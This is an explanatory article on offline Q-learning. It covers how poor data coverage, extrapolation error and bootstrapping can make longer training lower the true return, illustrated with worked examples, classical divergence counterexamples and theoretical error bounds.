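# Poor data coverage in offline Q-learning, and why longer training can make the policy worse

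## Q-learning from a fixed dataset, and what coverage means

Offline Q-learning learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out along the way. Each record shows a situation, what a person or machine did in it, how good the immediate result was, and what situation came next. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and is of most interest where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in clinical trials or autonomous driving. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) name two basic challenges. The records usually come from a way of acting that isn't the best one, and they contain few examples of some parts of the problem.

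Training a neural network for longer on the same data often produces a policy that earns less reward, even though the training loss may look fine. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, saw this decline on a physical cart-pole, a cart on a track that has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. They trained three networks from different random starting weights on data from 134 episodes of an earlier experiment, which had already produced a very good controller. After every fourth round of training, they ran the current policy on the real machine. All three networks performed well after about 64 to 80 rounds, but two had clearly deteriorated before round 400.

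### States, actions, returns and Q-values

For example, *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) uses eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into hourly steps, to study insulin dosing. The state describes the person's situation at each step by their average blood glucose, calories eaten and exercise intensity over the past hour. The action is one of four insulin dose levels, the lowest being no insulin. The reward is 0 if blood glucose stays in the normal range and negative otherwise.

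A state should contain everything in the past that is relevant to what happens next. Shi's statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that one hour of readings was enough. They stopped rejecting at four hours, so the last four hours of readings make a better state for this problem.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records, here the dosing habits of the six patients, and nobody needs to have written it down. The return of a policy is the total reward it earns when somebody actually runs it, with later rewards counting for less:

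$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Lange and colleagues use 0.98 by default, so a reward fifty steps ahead counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. Because outcomes are partly random, we compare policies by their expected return.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The optimal one, $Q^*$, assumes the best possible choices afterwards. Anyone who knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state, which is the greedy policy. What makes $Q^*$ learnable is a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

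$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \mid s,a\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over all the actions available there. The value of a dose now equals the expected reward for this hour plus the discounted value of the best dose in the next hour. The equation replaces an infinite sum of future rewards with one step of experience and the value at the next step.

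### How a network learns the values

Fitted Q-iteration turns the Bellman equation into a series of ordinary prediction problems. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons*, describe each round in the language of regression, with the state and action as predictors and a computed number as the response. The procedure runs as follows:

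1. Start with some network $Q_0$, usually with random weights.
2. For every recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, compute a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$. If the episode ended there, the target is just $r$.
3. Train a network to predict $y$ from $(s,a)$, and call the result $Q_{k+1}$.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new network.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward for the recorded hour was −1, and the current network estimates the values of the four doses in the next state as −6, −4, −3 and −5. The target is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7. It uses the highest of the four estimates, regardless of which dose the patient took in that next hour. The four include any dose that no patient ever took in such a state, for which the estimate is whatever the network happens to output. Computing one value estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping.

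The deep Q-network, or DQN, applies the same idea in smaller portions. It keeps two copies of the network: one with parameters $\phi$, which it trains, and an older copy with parameters $\bar\phi$, the target network, which it holds still. At each gradient step it draws a small batch $B$ of transitions and reduces the loss

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in B}\Big(Q_\phi(s,a) - \big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')\,\big]\Big)^2$$

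by adjusting $\phi$ alone. Every so often, say every 1,000 steps, it copies $\phi$ into $\bar\phi$ and carries on. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present fitted Q-iteration and DQN as settings of a single recipe that differ mainly in how much fitting takes place between one set of targets and the next. To make the recipe offline, one fills the store of transitions in advance and sets the number of newly collected ones to zero.

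When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, actor-critic methods train a second network (the actor) to choose actions, and use the value estimate of the chosen action in place of the maximum. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high value estimates, so, like the maximum, it tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated.

"Training for longer" therefore covers both more gradient steps, which bring the network closer to its current targets, and more rounds of new targets, which carry information backwards through time, one step per round. Lange and colleagues use this one-step-per-round limit to explain why their cart-pole needed 64 rounds or more: the best recorded episodes took about 45 to 70 steps to get the pole stably upright, and information about the low cost of that final state had to travel back to the start. If training stopped very early,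 the information would get only part of the way.

Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that, with exact calculation, each additional round shrinks the bound on the largest error by the factor $\gamma$. This guarantee no longer holds when a restricted family of functions has to approximate the targets. They cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy on the simpler task of evaluating one fixed policy, which shows that fitted-Q values can diverge even with infinite data, perfect fitting and a one-parameter linear model that contains the right answer. This can happen because each regression depends on the result of the last, and a model that can represent the final answer may be unable to represent the targets along the way.

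### Why acting corrects an overestimate

Imagine that the network overrates the highest insulin dose after heavy exercise. If the policy could act, it would give that dose, blood glucose would fall too low, and the bad reward would enter the data. The next fit would lower the value estimate. Overestimates of this kind are to some extent self-correcting online, because the greedy policy goes straight to the actions they concern. (An underrated action has no such luck, which is one reason why online methods deliberately try some actions at random.)

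In offline training, the agent can't try an overestimated action and correct the estimate from the result. The error therefore remains, and taking the maximum over actions carries it into the target for a preceding state. The next round of fitting then raises that state's value too. Levine and colleagues note that training evaluates the network only at states in the dataset, so only the action in a query can be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the finished policy runs in the world and reaches situations the dataset doesn't cover.

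They also quantify the second problem for imitation, a simpler task than Q-learning in which the learner sees the correct action for every recorded state. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate on such states and $H$ the number of steps. The best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$ when the data are fixed, but only as $H\epsilon$ when the learner can also visit states under its own policy and get the correct actions there. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake respectively, ignoring constant factors. The first is a worst case, in which one early mistake leads to states where the learner gets every later action wrong.

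Practical results support this, though less dramatically. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system that learned an effective policy from about 500,000 logged attempts and still improved considerably once it could make new attempts. On the cart-pole, a network trained only on replayed data took an average of 104 steps to get the pole steadily upright, and about 75 after a period of real interaction. But the version of the network saved one episode earlier had needed only 72 steps with no new data, so chance variation between neighbouring versions could account for most of the gain.

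### Coverage and positivity

The harm from the missing correction depends on what the dataset contains. Coverage is how well the dataset represents the state-action pairs that a policy of interest would visit, so it depends on the policy. Records of cautious dosing may cover another cautious policy well but an aggressive one hardly at all. Chen and colleagues point out that covering every pair is often unrealistic and may be unnecessary, since the aim is to find one good policy, not to evaluate all of them. Theorists measure the mismatch between a policy and the dataset with a concentrability coefficient, which bounds how much more often the policy visits a pair than the pair appears in the dataset.

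Positivity, a narrower idea from causal inference, requires the behaviour policy to give every relevant action a probability above zero in every relevant state. Jiang and Xie state a version for one target policy, in which the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same state. For finite amounts of data, they also need a limit on the ratio of the target policy's probability to the behaviour policy's. If the behaviour policy chose among the four insulin doses with equal probability, the ratio could never exceed 4. If it gave the highest dose once in a thousand times, positivity would still hold, but the ratio for a policy that always gives that dose would be 1,000.

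Some theorems assume the stronger requirement. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) separately assumes that the behaviour policy reaches every pair an optimal policy reaches, and that the frequency of each pair it reaches stays above some positive floor. The error bound grows with the square root of one over that floor, so lowering the floor from one in ten to one in a thousand makes the bound ten times looser, whether or not the recorded actions were good.

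Positivity at each step does not ensure coverage of whole sequences. In the cart-pole task, random pushes give every action a fair chance in every state. But Lange and colleagues note that purely random data would contain the upright position, the region that matters most, very rarely, if at all, because getting there takes a long run of well-timed pushes.

A state-action pair can be missing from the dataset for two reasons. The behaviour policy may never take the action in that state, for instance because a clinical guideline forbids it, and then more data from the same policy will never include it. The policy may also take the action occasionally, but by chance not in this dataset. If a dose has a probability of one in a thousand in a state that occurs 200 times, the chance that the dataset contains no example is about 82%, even though positivity holds.

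Longer training affects missing and rare pairs differently. The loss has no term for a missing pair, so its value estimate is extrapolated and drifts as updates to other pairs change the shared network weights. A rare pair has a target, but one based on only one or two outcomes. If the one patient who took the highest dose after exercise happened to eat a large meal soon afterwards, the recorded result will be good, and further gradient steps will fit that accident more closely.

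### Training loss, value estimate and true return

In offline Q-learning, the training loss measures how far the network's predictions are from their current targets. Those targets are computed using an earlier copy of the same network, so a small loss shows that the predictions are consistent with the network's own earlier estimates on the recorded state-action pairs. It gives no information about pairs missing from the dataset.

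Even on the recorded pairs, the loss is a poor measure of the Bellman error, which is the gap between a value estimate and the expected target. Jiang and Xie show that, when a fixed policy is evaluated and the same network supplies both the estimate and the target, the squared loss equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. This variance is harmless in ordinary regression, where label noise does not depend on the model, but Q-learning targets contain the network's own values. The variance therefore changes as the network changes, and the loss can rise or fall without the Bellman error doing the same. A small Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values either, because the largest error in the values can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest Bellman error, a factor of 50 at a discount factor of 0.98.

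The second curve is the value estimate, usually an average of the network's outputs over some set of states. It takes little computation, but it can mislead as a forecast of performance. Lange and colleagues find it useful for deciding when a network is ready for its first trial. It can also expose an error when its value is impossible. In the insulin problem, no reward exceeds zero, so any positive value estimate must be wrong. But a plausible estimate can also be wrong, and a rising one may mean either that the policy is improving or that overestimates are spreading.

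The true return is the reward the policy collects when it is actually run. Only plotting this return over the course of training shows whether longer training has done harm, and in a purely offline problem nobody can measure it. Lange and colleagues could plot it because they had access to the machine, and they conclude that offline training needs trials to show when to stop. Shi could not run such trials with the diabetes data, so the performance figures for each dosing policy, such as −90.82 with one hour of history and −52.57 with four, are off-policy estimates from a second round of fitted-Q calculations on held-out patients.

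### Four candidate causes

A true return that rises and then falls looks like overfitting, and many people call it that. Levine and colleagues prefer "unlearning". In the simulated running task they show, the decline persisted as the dataset grew, whereas ordinary overfitting should fade with more data. Lange and colleagues call their own decline similar to overfitting and leave its cause open. They saw it in all five of their interactive runs too, where fresh data kept arriving, so the lack of new data cannot be the whole explanation on that machine. At least four mechanisms could produce such a curve:

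- Out-of-distribution actions in the target: the maximum selects actions that the dataset hardly supports and whose values are too high, and bootstrapping passes the excess on to other states.
- Fitting noise in few samples: the network matches the accidental outcomes of rare pairs ever more closely, which is overfitting in the usual sense.
- Changes inside the network: long training towards moving targets alters the internal features, until the network can no longer give different states and actions the different values they need.
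- Error building up over long horizons: each round of targets inherits the errors of the round before, so that inaccuracies too small to matter in one step add up over many.

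## Two small examples worked by hand

Some of these mechanisms are easier to tell apart in problems small enough to solve by hand. Suppose we replace the network with a table that stores a separate value for each state-action pair, so that updating one pair's value doesn't change the others. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves what Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to in this case.

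### What a table of values converges to

Their theorem uses a second decision problem, $M_B$, which has the same states and actions as the real problem $M$ but takes its transition probabilities from the counts in the dataset $B$. If an action occurs ten times in some state and leads to state $x$ in seven of them, then in $M_B$ it leads to $x$ with probability 0.7. A state-action pair that never occurs in the dataset ends the episode immediately, with a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the Q-table. Q-learning on the dataset converges to the optimal values of $M_B$.

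Drawing transitions uniformly from the dataset is equivalent to drawing them from $M_B$, and every recorded state-action pair is drawn repeatedly. The classical convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies, provided that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. An unrecorded pair is never drawn, so its entry keeps its initial value.

Longer training therefore brings the table closer to the optimal values of $M_B$, which may be far from those of $M$. In the insulin problem, for example, no reward exceeds zero. If the table starts at zero, a dose that no patient took in a given state keeps the value 0, while any recorded dose that was followed by abnormal blood glucose ends up with a negative value. If every dose recorded in that state was followed by abnormal blood glucose, the greedy policy will choose a dose that no patient took there.

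Fujimoto and colleagues define the extrapolation error of a policy $\pi$ as the true value minus the value computed from the dataset, $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_B(s,a)$, so an overestimate gives a negative number. It satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon(s,a) ={}& \sum_{s'}\big(p_M(s'|s,a)-p_B(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_B(s',a')\Big)\\ &+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_M(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')\end{aligned}$$

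The top line covers errors that arise at this pair. For each possible next state, it multiplies the gap between the real probability $p_M$ and the recorded frequency $p_B$ by the outcome's value according to the dataset, which is the reward plus the discounted value of following $\pi$ from there. Wrong frequencies cause no error if all the outcomes are worth the same, because both sets of probabilities add up to one and the gaps cancel. For an unrecorded pair, the whole equation reduces to the true value minus the initial value.

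The bottom line adds the errors from later states, weighted by the real probability of reaching them and multiplied by the discount factor. Suppose the records for some pair are perfect, but it leads to a state where $\pi$ takes an action that the table overvalues by 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the top line is zero and the bottom line is −2.7. One step further back, the error is −2.43. So a pair with plenty of data can have a badly wrong value because a later pair has hardly any.

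The error is zero for every possible reward function only if the recorded frequencies match the real probabilities at every pair $\pi$ visits. One record of each such pair is enough if outcomes are deterministic, but random outcomes may require infinitely many.

### A rare action with one lucky outcome

This example has a single state, and every episode ends after one action. The dataset holds 901 records. In 900 of them, the behaviour policy took a common action and received a reward of 1, which this action always gives. In the other, it took a rare action and received 3. The rare action actually gives +3 or −3 with equal probability, so its true mean is 0 and the common action is better.

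All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each training step draws one record at random. Each draw of the rare action moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 3, so the estimate after $n$ draws is $3(1-0.9^n)$. These draws happen once every 901 steps on average. By step 901, the common action has had hundreds of updates and its estimate is practically 1.

| Updates to the rare action | Expected step | Its value estimate | Greedy choice | True expected return | Training loss |
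|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 901 | 0.30 | common | 1 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 1,802 | 0.57 | common | 1 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 2,703 | 0.81 | common | 1 | 0.0053 |
| 4 | 3,604 | 1.03 | rare | 0 | 0.0043 |
| 10 | 9,010 | 1.95 | rare | 0 | 0.0012 |
| 22 | 19,822 | 2.70 | rare | 0 | 0.0001 |

At the fourth update, the rare action's estimated value overtakes the common action's. The greedy policy is right until then, except possibly in the first few steps, and wrong afterwards. The training loss (the average squared error over the dataset) falls throughout, so it doesn't reveal the change. The highest value estimate rises from 1 towards 3, which looks like progress, while the true return drops from 1 to 0. The timing depends on random sampling, and the step at which the fourth update occurs has a standard deviation of about 1,800.

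In $M_B$ the rare action gives a reward of 3 every time, so choosing it is optimal there. To apply the error equation, we treat +3 and −3 as two different end states. Their real probabilities are both ½, and their recorded frequencies are 1 and 0. The error is (½ − 1) × 3 + (½ − 0) × (−3) = −3, which equals the action's true value of 0 minus its estimated value of 3.

The single record was equally likely to be −3. The rare action's estimate would then have fallen, and the greedy policy would have kept choosing the common action however long training lasted. The rare action's estimate is correct on average over many datasets, but the maximum equals that estimate only when it is too high. After long training, the higher of the two estimates is 3 in half of all datasets and 1 in the other half, so it averages 2, although the best action is worth 1.

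With ten rare actions, each recorded once, the chance that at least one was recorded with the lucky reward of +3 is $1-(1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%, so the fully trained policy is almost certain to choose an action worth 0. The decline also tends to come sooner when there are more rare actions. If five of the ten were lucky, the first of those five to reach its fourth update does so after about 1,800 steps on average.

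More data of the same kind would help in this example. A dataset a hundred times larger would hold about 100 records of a given rare action, and the chance that their average exceeds 1 is about 0.04%. But Chen and colleagues point out that picking the action with the best average can fail at any dataset size, even when the best action dominates the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves such a result for one good action with a fixed reward and poor ones that share the remaining probability equally. If the list of actions were fixed and each had some chance of appearing, all the averages would eventually settle. The failure can persist only if the problem changes as the dataset grows, so that poor actions stay rare however many records there are. Many real problems roughly fit this pattern, because describing states and actions in finer detail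 uses up the extra data.

### Early stopping as accidental pessimism

Anyone who stopped training at step 2,000 in this example would probably get the right policy. The reason lies in the starting value. If the table starts at $Q_0$ instead of 0, the rare action's estimate after $n$ updates is

$$(1-0.9^n)\times 3 + 0.9^n\times Q_0,$$

a weighted average of the recorded outcome and the initial value. After 2,000 steps the initial value still has an average weight of about 80% for the rare action and practically none for the common one. Stopping early thus pulls the estimates of rarely recorded actions towards the initial value, and 0 happens to be below the 1 that the common action earns. Shi and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks, where fewer training steps may act like a penalty on the Q-function.

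If both values start at 5, the first step almost certainly samples the common action and lowers its estimate to 4.6, while the rare action's estimate stays at 5. From then on, the common action's estimate falls towards 1 and the rare action's towards 3. The rare action looks better from the start, so stopping early doesn't help.

If the one recorded outcome had been −3 and the starting value 5, longer training would improve the policy. The rare action's estimate would fall below 1 at its seventh update, expected near step 6,300, and the greedy policy would be wrong until then and right afterwards. Whether a short or a long run is better for the same dataset can therefore depend on the starting value, which does not come from the data.

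A low starting value can also make the policy miss a good action. If the rare action had really given a reward of 3 every time, a policy saved at step 2,000 would probably have missed it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that for one-state problems, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic choices are all optimal in the worst case, and each can beat the others on particular problems. Pessimism does better when the good actions are common in the dataset, as they are in this example.

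In online learning, the danger comes from low starting values. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives an example with one state and two actions, which have rewards of 0.1 and 1. Both values start at 0, and a greedy agent picks its first action at random. Half the time it picks the worse action, whose value then rises above 0, so it never tries the other. If both values had started at 5, it would have tried both actions. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't try new actions, so optimistic starting values add risk without helping it explore.

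Early stopping also differs from deliberate pessimism because its effect wears off. A penalty based on the number of records stays the same unless the dataset changes, whereas the influence of the initial value shrinks by a tenth with every update. With a neural network, it is hard to predict even whether the initial values will pull the estimates up or down, because they come from random weights.

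### A missing pair with a shared parameter

In a table, a state-action pair missing from the data keeps its initial value. When pairs share parameters, the missing pair's value depends on what the model learns about other pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions in each, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The only reward is 1, for taking $a_1$ in $s_0$. The dataset contains one record of each step of the optimal behaviour, which takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ to reach $s_1$, then $a_0$ in $s_1$ to return. They apply kernel-based reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of an action from records of the same action in similar states.

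With only one record of each action, the method gives each action the same value in both states. At a discount factor of 0.9, these values are about 5.26 for $a_1$ and 4.74 for $a_0$, and both are correct for the recorded pairs. The data came entirely from optimal behaviour, but the greedy policy is bad because it also takes $a_1$ in $s_1$, where that action earns nothing and was never tried.

The values in that example at least settle, but they may not if the unsupported value also enters the training target. The second example has two consecutive state-action pairs and a model with a single parameter $w$, which estimates the earlier pair's value as $w$ and the later pair's as $2w$. All rewards are zero, so both true values are 0 and the model can represent them exactly with $w=0$. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and $w$ starts at 1.

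Suppose the dataset contains only the earlier pair. Its target is the discounted value of the later one, 0.9 × 2$w$ = 1.8$w$, while its current estimate is $w$. The gap is 0.8$w$, and a gradient step closes a tenth of it:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\times(1.8w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

This raises the earlier pair's estimate by 8%. The later pair's estimate depends on the same parameter, so it also rises by 8%. The target rises with it, so the gap never closes. After 100 steps $w$ has grown about 2,200-fold, although every reward has been zero.

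Suppose the earlier state also offers a safe action with a correct value of 1, and $w$ starts at 0.1. After 30 steps, $w$ has grown past 1, and the greedy policy switches from the safe action to one that earns nothing.

A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, and a target network doesn't prevent it either. If the target stays fixed until the model has fitted it, the loss falls to zero within each round, but every round multiplies $w$ by 1.8. Thirteen rounds produce roughly the same growth as the 100 steps above, and checking the loss only at the end of each round would not reveal it.

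The loop depends on the shared parameter. A table with initial values of 1 and 2 would move the earlier pair to 1.8 and leave the later one at 2. Both values would be wrong, but they would then stay fixed.

Records of the later pair can break the loop. The episode ends there, so the target is 0 and the estimate is 2$w$. Because the later pair's value changes twice as fast as $w$, the gradient step has an extra factor of 2:

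$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\times(0-2w)\times 2 = 0.6\,w$$

One such update undoes more than six steps of growth. If the later pair makes up a fraction $p$ of the samples, the expected factor per step is $1.08(1-p) + 0.6p = 1.08 - 0.48p$. This equals 1 at $p = 1/6$. Above that fraction the expected value of $w$ decays to the correct answer, and below it the expected value grows without limit. (A typical run is a little more forgiving than the average, which a few exceptional runs dominate. At this learning rate, most runs shrink once $p$ exceeds about 13%.)

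If a policy always went from the earlier pair to the later one, its data would contain both equally often. With $p$ at one half, $w$ would shrink by an average of 16% per step. The danger comes from records that end or branch off before the later pair, as happens when the behaviour policy takes a different action from the one the maximum selects.

Fujimoto and colleagues list three sources of extrapolation error, and all three appear in these examples. When $p$ is zero, data for the later pair are absent. When $p$ is above zero but below one sixth, the pair is in the dataset but has too little weight in the loss, which they call training mismatch. The lucky reward in the one-state problem is an example of what they call model bias, the gap between recorded frequencies and real probabilities. Giving the later pair more weight would fix the mismatch, but no weighting can help if the pair has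 no records.

### The classical counterexamples

The example with $w$ and $2w$ is a variant of a much older one in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996), the source of the result mentioned earlier about one-parameter models that diverge even with perfect fitting. The older example also values two states at $w$ and $2w$, and all costs are zero. The first state always leads to the second, which then leads back to itself forever instead of ending the episode. A year earlier, *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave counterexamples in which the parameters of linear models grow to infinity under Q-learning and under TD(0), the one-step method for evaluating a fixed policy.

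Each round of their procedure fits both states at once, with equal weight, by choosing the new $w$ that minimises

$$(w - 2\gamma w_{\text{old}})^2 + (2w - 2\gamma w_{\text{old}})^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\, w_{\text{old}}$. The values diverge whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they happen to grow by the same 8%, this time per round.

In this example, $w$ diverges even though both states are fully represented. The later state's target in the loop is 0.9 × 2$w$ instead of 0, so it pulls $w$ down far more weakly than it would if the episode ended there. Repeating the calculation with one-at-a-time updates shows that the later state would need to make up more than two thirds of the samples, compared with one sixth when the episode ends, so equal weighting is not enough. No single amount of data always prevents divergence, because the amount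 needed depends on what happens after the poorly covered pair.

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) adds two actions to this example. The behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability in both states, so positivity holds. The task is to evaluate the policy that always goes right. Yet $w$ grows. If $w$ is 10, a step right from the earlier state raises it to 11.6, while a step right from the later state lowers it only to 9.2, and the two kinds of step are equally common. (The updates are twice as large as in the calculation above, to make up for the behaviour policy going right only half the time.)

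They explain that data from the target policy would prevent this, because each trajectory would have to continue from the highly valued state until a large reward arrived or the estimate fell. Under another policy, a trajectory can leave that path before either happens. They fix this by weighting each state by how much time the target policy would spend there, with suitable discounting, if it took over from the behaviour policy. The weights are 0.5 for the earlier state and 9.5 for the later one, so the later state has 95% of the total, well above two thirds, and the method becomes stable.

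Other methods can restore convergence. Baird proposed gradient descent on the Bellman error, but this requires two independent next states from the same pair, which a log of real events seldom provides. Yao (2023) recounts in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that later gradient-based methods removed the divergence on Baird's example. Lim and Lee (2025) prove in *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the divergence also disappears if each target sums enough recorded rewards before adding a value estimate. In the example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, an $n$-step target multiplies $w$ by $1.2\gamma^n$ per round, so two steps are enough at a discount factor of 0.9. Lim and Lee's own example, with values $w$ and $3w$ and a discount factor of 0.99, would need 19 steps. None of these methods helps if the later pair is missing from the dataset, because no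 recorded sequence then passes through it.

It's less clear how often large networks behave like this. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), values diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments. The researchers' explanation is that a large network can match its targets almost perfectly, so the fitting step adds little distortion. But their main test of this used exact updates on every state-action pair, so it is weak evidence about what happens when data is missing. Fujimoto and colleagues did see deep networks' value estimates diverge on fixed datasets.

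### Slow fitting and runaway growth

In the one-state example, the table slowly fits noise. Its estimate for the rare action converges to 3, the only outcome on record. Because the action did yield 3 once, nobody could tell from the number alone that the estimate is wrong. More records of the rare action would help, but a larger model wouldn't, because a table already fits every record separately.

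The example with the shared parameter shows divergence. It involves no noise, and a million more records of the earlier pair would change nothing, but a modest share of records of the later pair would stop the divergence. The problem soon becomes visible in the value estimate, because rewards that are all zero cannot add up to 2,200. A network trained on a real dataset can have both problems at once, and a fall in its true return doesn't show which one caused it.

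## Theory: what can be learned at each level of coverage

In the worked examples, a single lucky record or missing pair ruined the greedy policy. Theorists study the general problem by proving limits on how much worse a policy learned from a dataset can be than the best one. These limits depend on the dataset's coverage and on which functions the model can represent.

### How errors accumulate from round to round

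Let $\mathcal{T}Q$ be the ideal target computed from a Q-function, that is, the exact expected value of the reward plus the discounted maximum in the next state. After round $k$ of fitted Q-iteration, $\delta_k = |Q_k - \mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}|$ is the new fitting error and $\zeta_k = |Q_k - Q^*|$ is the total error. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, start their analysis from an inequality between them:

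$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big]$$

The bound follows from splitting the distance between $Q_k$ and $Q^*$ into two parts, from $Q_k$ to the ideal target and from the ideal target to $Q^*$. The first part is $\delta_k$ by definition. Since $Q^*$ is its own ideal target, the second part comes only from using $Q_{k-1}$ instead of $Q^*$ in the next state. The maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries, which gives the last term.

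If the fitting error never exceeds $\epsilon$ at any pair in any round, the errors add up to a geometric series:

$$\zeta_k \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k \max \zeta_0$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 100. Fitting errors of 0.01 then add up to at most 1. An initial error of 100 still contributes up to 37 after 100 rounds, but only 0.004 after 1,000.

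Training can keep $\delta_k$ small at recorded state-action pairs, but nothing limits it at missing ones, and their errors enter the training targets through the maximum over actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, such an error takes 69 backup steps to shrink by half.

### The guarantee for fitted Q-iteration

Regression keeps the average error over the dataset small, whereas the recursion needs small errors wherever a policy might go. The concentrability coefficient connects the two. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simplified version of a definition from 2003:

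$$C = \max_{\nu,\,s,\,a}\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the data come from, and $\nu$ ranges over every distribution of state-action pairs that some policy produces at some time step. If $C$ is 16, no policy ever visits a pair with more than 16 times its probability in the data. A mean squared error of 0.01 over the data is then at most 0.16 over the pairs that any policy visits at a given time step.

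Chen and Jiang also assume completeness, meaning that the model can represent the ideal target computed from any Q-function in its class. This is stronger than realizability, the assumption that the model can represent $Q^*$. The earlier one-parameter model with values $w$ and $2w$ satisfies realizability, because $w=0$ is correct, but its targets are $1.8w$ and 0, which it cannot represent together when $w$ is nonzero. Making a model larger never breaks realizability, but it can break completeness, because the model must also represent the targets computed from the added functions.

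With both assumptions, the shortfall of the greedy policy after $k$ rounds satisfies, in simplified form,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k) \le \frac{2\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon_{\text{fit}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\gamma^k V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the largest root-mean-square fitting error of any round, measured over the data distribution. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the accumulation of errors over rounds. Another appears because a greedy policy with slightly wrong values can lose a little at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) divides the fitting error into a part due to the limits of the model, which more data cannot reduce, and a sampling part that shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

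With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes $20{,}000\,(\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon_{\text{fit}} + 0.99^k)$. The table uses a very small fitting error of 0.00001.

| Rounds | Term that shrinks with rounds | Bound if C = 1 | Bound if C = 100 | Bound if C is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,321 | 7,321 | 7,323 | none |
| 500 | 131 | 132 | 133 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 2.86 | none |
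| 2,000 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | 2.00 | none |

No policy can fall short by more than 100 here, so the bound is useless before about round 530, even with perfect coverage. In Chen and Jiang's theorem, the number of records needed also grows with $C/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall as a fraction of $V_{\max}$. For a shortfall of 10% at this discount factor, that is ten billion times $C$, not counting constants and a term for the size of the model class. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary problems often need far fewer records.

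### What the bound implies about longer training

When $C$ is finite and the fitting error stays below a fixed level, further rounds can only improve the guarantee, because the coverage term does not depend on $k$ and the other term shrinks as $k$ grows. The actual return may still rise and fall within the bound, and Chen and Jiang note that fitted Q-iteration can oscillate without converging.

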